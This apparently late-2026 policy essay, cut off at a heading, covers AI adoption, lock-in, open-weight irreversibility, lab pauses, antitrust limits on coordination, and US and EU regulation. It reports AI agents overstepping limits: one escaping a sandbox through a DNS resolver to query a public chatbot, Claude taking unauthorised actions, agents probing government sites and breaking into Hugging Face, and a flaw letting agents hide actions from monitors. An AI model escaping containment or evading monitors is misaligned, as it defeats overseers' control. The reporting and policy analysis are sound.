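By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, and more than 100 million of them paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. It had passed a billion in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use it more often over time and for a wider range of tasks.

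Consumers can switch between chatbots easily because they all accept ordinary language. They are more attached to having a chatbot than to any one supplier, though some become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, complaints led it to restore the model for paying users within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February, when only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The users who complained wanted to keep an old model, and a cap on new models would let them do so.

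Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. Between 17% and 20% of American firms used it from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large firms use it more, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the share from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Workers seem to be ahead of their employers. About 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, Allen reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

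These surveys measure use rather than dependence, so they count a firm that drafts a few letters with AI the same as one that could not answer its customers without it. Comparisons over time also need care because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, not just in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). Still, about four in five American firms did not report using AI in early 2026, so most could hardly have been locked in by then.

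In software, by contrast, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, about half a normal working week. At Anthropic itself, more than 80% of the code entering production systems comes from Claude models, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Each engineer was shipping about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the amount of useful work may not have grown as much.

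At that volume, human review has become the bottleneck, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. If engineers no longer know their own systems well, they will need AI to maintain them, and going back to working without it will become harder each year. AI is also taking on parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models must reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

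Physical infrastructure creates a different kind of dependence. A power station built for a data centre can run for decades, far longer than the data centre's servers, and its owner will want a customer throughout. If the station has a good connection to the grid, that customer need not be training larger models or even be an AI company. Towns that rely on a data centre for jobs and taxes may be harder to satisfy, since they need that site to stay open.

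Government dependence is harder to judge, partly because much military use is secret. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In February 2026, during a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Anthropic challenged the order in court. The six months give a rough idea of how long officials thought changing suppliers would take. Giving up AI altogether would probably take longer, because the department could not switch to another company's models.

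### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it at any time, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It loses that power if it publishes the weights. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allowed anyone to copy, alter and redistribute them. A government could order websites to delete the weights, but it could not find every private copy.

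Released model weights are harder to track down than asbestos, which inspectors can locate in a building. People can also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, or use it as the starting point for a more capable one. Publication is therefore the one part of AI that is already strictly irreversible, however many people use the model.

The effect applies only to models that developers have already published. A published model does not become more capable on its own, and running a large model for many users takes a lot of specialised chips, which only a few companies can supply. Governments could still restrict the next release, but every release before then permanently raises the capability available to anyone.

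### Dependence on the next model

If governments capped frontier AI at its present level, programmers, government offices and ChatGPT users could carry on as before, because nobody relies on models that don't exist yet. Some people would lose benefits they had hoped for, such as a medicine that a stronger model might have discovered. That loss could be very large, but it is not lock-in, because nobody would have to rebuild a system or relearn a skill.

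Developers come closest to depending on ever stronger models, since they have signed contracts they can pay for only if they grow rapidly. Customers can also come to depend on progress if they plan around it, for instance by cutting staff because they expect next year's model to do the work. Computer security may be another case, because defenders need better models if attackers are getting them. A cap would protect defenders only if it also held back attackers.

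A cap on the next generation of models also avoids much of Collingridge's dilemma. The next model is still easy to limit, and the current one provides some evidence about the next one's dangers. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, gave regulators a warning that the makers of the first cars never had. A stronger model may fail in new ways, so the evidence is imperfect, but regulators would know far more than Collingridge assumed.

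The advantage disappears with each release, because once customers have built products on a new model, a government that wants to go back to the previous one has to take something away from them. Each year of waiting therefore raises the lowest cap that would be easy to accept. Governments and companies could slow this process by keeping their options open, which Collingridge also recommended. A hospital could keep staff who know how to work without its AI system, and a software company could require its engineers to understand any code they approve.

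Dependence on AI is growing fastest inside AI companies. In under a year and a half, the share of Anthropic's code written by hand fell from nearly all to less than a fifth, while most ordinary businesses had yet to adopt AI at all. Such a company could still easily follow a rule that delayed the use of each new model in research, like Anthropic's own 14-day wait, because its engineers could keep using the previous model. A ban on all AI-run research would be much harder to follow, and it gets harder as engineers lose the habit of doing the work themselves.

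## Why do AI firms not hold back alone or agree among themselves?

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most, and it probably helped OpenAI gain a lead among consumers that it has kept ever since.

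### What a firm loses by slowing alone

*裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停*, from Tencent's technology news service 腾讯科技, gives the example of a developer that postpones a release by three months for safety checks, while a rival launches its next model a week later. Programmers move to the rival's tools, business customers follow, and investors lose confidence. The market can shift that quickly. OpenAI's revenue was about three times Anthropic's in 2025, according to tracking data cited by 腾讯科技, but Anthropic's was larger by the second quarter of 2026.

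A company that holds back can also lose staff. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and researchers who want to work on the strongest models have little reason to stay at a company that has stopped building them. Investors expect growth, and Anthropic also needs growth to pay for the computers it has promised to rent.

A company that falls behind may also lose influence over the rules. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone "would be insufficient". This reasoning has some merit, since governments tend to consult the developers who know what the newest models can do. But it's a convenient belief for a company, because it lets the company treat any commercial setback as a setback for safety and justify almost any pace of development.

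### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

All of these losses grow with the length of a slowdown, and the clearest recent slowdown was short. On 20 September 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent on a search task in a sandbox without internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent found it could still reach a DNS resolver, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot.

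OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. On 25 September the company announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and had stopped any use of them with tools, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). ChatGPT and the models OpenAI sells to developers kept running, so the pause did not interrupt sales. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped. It had already penalised such escapes in that run, and the replacement run will include further measures to keep the model on its task.

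OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted between six and eleven days, depending on how soon after the escape it began. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead. During the pause, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. According to Constantin, OpenAI later described a "real competitive cost", which would have included the lost time and the abandoned run.

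Google unveiled its Gemini 4 Argon model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google was probably not exploiting the pause, because the head of its DeepMind division had already said on 23 September that Gemini 4 was nearly ready, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*.

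In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's first one, which began in late July and lasted two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after Claude took unauthorised actions in tests (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, 北京商报 reported.

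Firms do sometimes stop alone, but both companies were repairing their own containment, and another break-in would have hurt the company responsible more than anyone else. Their decisions to stop don't show that a company would slow down when nothing has just gone wrong. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run comes closer, since Landymore reports that Amodei described it as proactive and not a response to a particular incident.

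OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Earlier in the year, a review by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, Reuters reported. The company expects to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). After the first pause, its chief scientist had already called for tools to coordinate such pacing across laboratories and countries, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

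### How written promises treat competition

Companies had tried to decide in advance when they would stop. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own security and safety requirements. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities advanced faster than the company could meet the corresponding requirements. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments.

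Version 2.0, published in October 2024, widened the exception. If any other frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. In Tan's model of a race already under way, competitors likewise disregard any danger that a rival will create anyway.

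The policy still had practical effects. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make weapons capable of causing mass casualties.

In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause. It separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a safety roadmap. It would still delay development if it had a significant lead and saw a serious risk of catastrophe. But Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. Anthropic has since delayed a training run with rivals close behind, which shows that it can do more than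 it promises, but its rivals can rely only on what it has promised.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, how far OpenAI may relax its requirements depends on how careless its competitor is.

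The same version requires safeguards during development as well as before release once a model's capabilities are "critical". According to Fortune, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its Astra model had crossed that threshold in cybersecurity, so pausing was consistent with the company's own rules.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. When it revised the framework in February 2025, it presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted something similar, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did. It revised the framework again in September 2025, extending its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models able to speed up AI research.

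By early 2026, all three companies had made their restraint depend partly on their rivals' behaviour. Such conditional commitments are more candid than promises nobody expects to survive competition, but they are fragile, because if one company releases a dangerous system, the others may loosen their safeguards too. If five developers had such commitments and each independently had a 5% chance per year of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 23%.

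These policies were also meant to fulfil a joint promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set their own thresholds and faced no penalty for breaking these commitments.

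METR counted twelve companies with published policies by March 2025, and some signatories missed the deadline. The Paris summit gave more attention to investment than to safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. California later required large developers to publish a framework, but the promise to stop, which would have burdened the companies far more, remained voluntary.

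### The race to the top

Amodei believes that competition can also make companies more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". The argument, as Amodei set it out in November 2026 and in his September essay, has five premises:

1. The danger from AI isn't fixed. It depends on how carefully developers build and test their systems, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.
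2. Many organisations are able to build powerful AI, so a careful company that stays out does not prevent it.
3. A company can build carefully and still succeed commercially.
4. Rivals will copy a careful company. They can use the safety techniques it publishes, and they will match its practices to avoid losing staff, customers and good publicity.
5. What the world gains from this copying outweighs the harm done by adding another fast developer.

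Amodei's main evidence that firms copy each other's responsible practices comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited from thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of one of its responsible practices. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. The dates of the safety frameworks fit this account, since OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed five months later.

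Interest in a practice does not guarantee adoption, though, and Amodei is judging his own company's strategy. The argument is also harder to extend to speed, because a rival that copies a popular safety practice may win back the recruits it was losing, whereas one that declines to copy a slowdown wins customers. The same market forces that spread safety frameworks can therefore work against restraint, and the frameworks themselves acquired exceptions that apply when competitors are careless.

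Critics object that people who enter the industry to make it safer mostly speed up the race. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety. Both became strong competitors. In Gan's model, too, each extra company adds to the pressure to race.

Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He replies that he never meant the strategy as a rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and he thinks its record vindicates the strategy despite many mistakes. Gan treats all companies as alike, whereas Amodei claims that Anthropic changes how the others behave.

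In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens the case for staying in front, because Anthropic could slow down somewhat and still keep part of its influence. Nobody has measured either effect, and doing so would be hard without knowing how the industry would have developed if Anthropic had never existed. The evidence so far makes it plausible that Anthropic has spread some safety practices, but not that it has persuaded a rival to slow down.

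### Why rivals cannot simply agree

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. A contract between them to slow down could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, the foundation of US competition law, which forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that breaks it can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, and its executives up to ten years in prison. Customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses.

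Courts judge most agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing any harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds, including bare agreements between rivals to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. An agreement to release better models more slowly keeps improved products from customers, so a court could see it as restricting output. A judge might hesitate to apply the *per se* rule to such an unfamiliar arrangement, but the companies would still have to defend it under the rule of reason.

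AI companies that agreed to slow down probably could not defend the agreement in a US court by arguing that competition is dangerous, though that would be their most natural defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make exceptions. The AI companies would do better to argue that their agreement helped competition, for instance by giving customers reason to trust AI products.

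Competition law also covers agreements about the pace of innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by accepting a ban on such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among AI companies to hold back development would be a similar restraint, although it would apply to a technology that may endanger the public rather than one that protects it.

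Shared safety standards carry less legal risk. Many industries have standards bodies, which are generally lawful if they are open and do not favour particular competitors. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, endorsed by other AI leaders, for a body that would test frontier models across the industry. Altman has also backed shared standards and independent auditors, according to *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala).

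| Arrangement | Likely treatment under US competition law |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by its own decision | Lawful |
| Companies share test methods and reports of accidents | Usually lawful if they do not exchange prices or product plans |
| Companies adopt a minimum safety standard that any developer can meet | Rule of reason, with a good chance of approval |
| Companies agree not to release a model until it passes an outside test | Uncertain, because the standard also delays products |
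| Companies agree on a maximum rate of progress or a common delay in training | High risk, possibly illegal *per se* |
| Companies jointly ask the government for a speed limit | Protected as political petitioning |
| Companies obey a speed limit that Congress has enacted | Lawful |

Standards can keep competitors out. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their supporters to exclude a plastic alternative. Some critics suspect that an AI slowdown could have a similar effect, consolidating the power of the biggest laboratories just as others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Altman and Brockman themselves describe competition as a way to prevent a concentration of power.

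A government could remove most of the legal risk, which is why Amodei wants its support. Congress could pass an exemption for safety agreements. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can already approve voluntary agreements for national defence and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government did this for medical supplies in 2020. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, although private plaintiffs could still sue.

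Informal government encouragement would not be enough to protect AI firms from antitrust charges if they agreed on limits. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had gone along with their scheme to support petrol prices. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring criminal charges, so a friendly administration could be out of office before the risk had passed.

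The US authorities have given companies little reason to feel safe from antitrust action. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In May 2025 they supported a group of states that accused BlackRock and other asset managers of using their shareholdings to reduce coal production, partly through climate initiatives. The agencies argued that climate goals do not excuse a coordinated cut in output, which is a bad sign for companies that want to coordinate on AI safety. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on new guidance. An antitrust exemption would probably need the support of President Trump, who told reporters in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

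Competition law is a serious obstacle to AI companies agreeing among themselves to slow development, but it doesn't explain why none slows down alone, since any of them can lawfully do so. A company that would rather not slow down may use the law as an excuse.

### Promises that depend on other promises

Instead of signing a contract, each company could publicly promise to hold back if the others do. But if two companies make this promise and both keep racing, neither has broken it, because each is still waiting for the other to hold back.

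A more precise promise can remove the deadlock. A company could promise to follow a stated limit from 1 March if every developer on a list has made the same promise by then, and to continue as long as an auditor confirms that all of them are complying. Signing would not restrict the company until every developer on the list had signed. Many treaties similarly take effect only once enough countries have ratified them.

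A company still finds it hard to be sure that several rivals will all hold back. In the earlier assurance game, it had to be 87.5% sure of its single rival. If it has four rivals that decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the agreement by racing, it must be almost 97% sure of each. It also has no promise from any developer missing from the list.

False reports of cheating can also end the agreement. Suppose an auditor checks five companies every quarter, and each check has a 2% chance of wrongly finding that a compliant company has cheated. The chance of at least one false report is 33% within a year and 70% within three years. If a single report releases every company from its commitments, the agreement will probably collapse even though nobody has cheated. The companies could require a second inspection before anyone may respond, but that would give a real cheat more time.

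A promise to hold back can also fail because its conditions are vague. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI decides which projects count as safety-conscious and how close they are to success, and it has continued to compete with Anthropic.

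Even making such an offer can be legally risky. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, told investors that it would stop undercutting its only rival, but would resume the price war if the rival did not respond in kind. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not agreed to anything, and in 2006 Valassis accepted an order not to do it again. The head of an AI company who offered to slow down if competitors did would be making a similar proposal about the speed of development. Companies can avoid this risk by promising to support a law that binds them all, but they then depend on a government to pass it.

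## Why have governments not capped their own firms' AI development?

A government could solve the problem between its own firms by passing a law that sets the same limit for all of them. No firm would then fall behind a domestic rival by obeying the limit, and competition law would not be an obstacle. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although its own scenario puts international coordination first.

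No government has passed a law capping its own firms' AI development. The White House has asked companies to check themselves, while some American states and the European Union require them to disclose and manage their risks.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees all of this. The signatories accepted that it might eventually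 make sense to turn these measures into law, but the Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

Officials and the companies first agreed on deadlines for the Accord on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have held a board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could meet every deadline and train a far more capable model in the meantime.

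Gan applied his model of three racing companies to the Accord and found that it would not slow them, because each would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits might make the companies more careful, but greater care alone would leave much of the risk. If every company raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in his main scenario would fall from 75% to 54%. If they also kept to a common pace, it would fall to about 4%. The exact figures depend on Gan's pessimistic starting point, but audits that don't limit speed would not reduce the incentive to race.

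Federal officials also review frontier models under a voluntary framework that followed an executive order of 2 June. The government kept the framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it.

### What state and European laws require

The binding laws go further than the Accord, but mostly in what companies must reveal.

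| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | Does it limit development? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
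| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure the most capable models, report serious incidents | Not directly, though the European Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU |

In June 2025, New York's Senate voted 58 to 1 for a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law left out the ban. In 2024, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which contained a similar ban, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Both bills could have kept a dangerous model off the market, though neither capped capabilities.

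The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer above this threshold takes on extra duties, including reporting serious incidents, but may continue development. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot stop a training run in California, and the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The reach of the reporting duty is also uncertain, because the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems rather than the models inside them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that a purely literal reading would risk defeating the duty's purpose.

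In July 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027, and its duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The delay weakens protection for people assessed using these systems, but it barely affects the pace of frontier AI.

### Amodei's five principles and the bills in Congress

Amodei's essay of November 2026 asks for much more. His five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, sets out what each would require:

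1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
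5. Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up.

The first and third would produce information, the second would let somebody act on it, and the last two would limit development directly. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the waiting period, several times the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. If a company produced a much better model every four months, a 90-day wait would leave it only about a month to use each one in research before the next arrived, so the rule would slow self-improvement but not stop it.

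Amodei's position had changed a lot in six months. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted Trump's executive order to go further and require testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and thought tougher rules might become necessary later.

Congress has drafted several AI bills but passed none. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a stronger Senate draft, which would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block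 unsafe models, but would also override state laws.

The industry mainly wants a federal law to override state AI laws, so that is the main concession supporters of regulation can offer in exchange for federal rules. They risk giving up the state laws for a weak federal one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

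That September, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), two senators from opposite parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressed for a vote on their own AI bill. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the wider Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found that the only measure Congress seemed able to pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Democrats then did well in those elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not end the patchwork of state laws.

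### Concentrated losers and scattered winners

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. In the large group, everyone benefits from a campaign whether or not they helped to pay for it, so most people don't pay.

Suppose a limit would cost each of six companies $10 billion and would be worth $500 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $170 billion and the companies would lose $60 billion. But if one company can reduce the limit's chance of passing by five percentage points by spending $100 million, it avoids an expected loss of $500 million, even if the other five spend nothing. A citizen who gives $100 to the opposing campaign comes out ahead only if the gift raises the limit's chance of passing by more than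 20 percentage points.

The known spending is lopsided, as Olson would expect. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 on all issues, including AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that prefers a light national standard to state rules, raised $125 million that year. Meta set aside another $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

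However, Olson's theory treats an industry as one group with one interest, and the AI industry is divided over regulation. Anthropic is funding the campaign to regulate it. Greg Brockman and his wife were among the largest donors to Leading the Future, yet in November 2026 Brockman and Altman called for limits on how capable AI may become. The losses from a limit may also be smaller than lobbyists suggest. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% the morning it announced its training delay and asked Congress for a speed limit. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter or the law unlikely to pass, but they did not react as if restraint would seriously harm the company.

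### People who think a limit would be a mistake

Lobbying matters more because many people sincerely disagree that AI needs a limit. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, which gives society time to adapt. They would rather strengthen defences against misuse than restrict development. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities or create severe risks. They favour preparing now because the risks could be so serious.

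Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that most ordinary businesses adopt AI slowly. But the dangers Amodei and the employees describe start inside the AI companies, where adoption has been extremely fast. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still in testing, so other businesses' slow adoption would not have prevented the break-in.

Other opponents of a limit believe in the power of AI and want it sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today might reasonably accept a considerable risk of catastrophe, because superintelligence could save them from disease and ageing. About 62 million people die each year. On the assumption most favourable to moving quickly, superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, so a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance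 of a disaster that killed everyone by more than about three quarters of a percentage point, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for it.

So the argument for speed succeeds only if delay does very little to make AI safer. Some people believe that, and nobody can measure the effect well enough to prove them wrong. But the argument is stronger against a long halt than against pacing. Bostrom himself sees a case for a short pause in the final stage, once there is a powerful system to study.

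A third group fears the agency that would enforce a cap more than it fears AI. An agency that can block training runs needs access to companies' computers and secrets, and officials could use its powers to reward friends and punish critics. If the Trump administration had held licensing power during its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, it could have threatened the company's entire business.

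The best reply is that officials already intervene without clear rules. They held back particular models in the summer of 2026, and they review others under a framework that the public could not read. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal in court would give officials more formal power but less discretion. It would not protect anyone from a government that ignores the courts, so no safeguard in a bill will be enough for people who expect such a government.

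### Distrust of the people asking

Some critics accept that AI needs rules but don't want AI companies to write them. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, yet expects his proposals to favour Anthropic and to change whenever they hinder the company. He asks who would pay the evaluators embedded in AI companies. If they earned a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, he argues, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company, but if the company's backers paid them well, they would hardly be independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts. He also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

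The writer Cory Doctorow has long argued that warnings about all-powerful AI serve as advertising for the companies that sell it, and distract from harms such as bosses replacing workers with software that does the job badly. Ben Horowitz is more concerned about harm to small companies. *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), which he wrote with his partner Marc Andreessen, complains that large companies use regulation to shut out small ones. Horowitz has a stake in the issue, since his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups and is one of the main funders of Leading the Future.

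The companies have earned some of this distrust. On the day they signed the Accord, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before its models broke into outside systems, and that executives had dismissed those concerns (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

But a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and its effect on competitors depends on the details. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. The state laws partly address this by reserving their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would burden the leader most, since companies further back could use the time to catch up. A licence with high fixed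 costs, or a freeze that kept companies in their current positions, would be much better for incumbents.

Karpf's worry about captured evaluators applies more to the Accord, under which each company hires its own auditor, than to Anthropic's June proposal. That proposal would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer, and its system for rating and assigning them would prevent companies from choosing the most lenient one. These rules wouldn't stop staff from moving between evaluators and developers, but a law could also require a waiting period before such moves.

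The critics disagree on a remedy. Karpf wants a stronger government that keeps the industry at a distance, while Horowitz wants fewer rules. Both could oppose the same bill, which makes it harder to build a majority even when most people dislike the present arrangement.

### What polls and votes suggest

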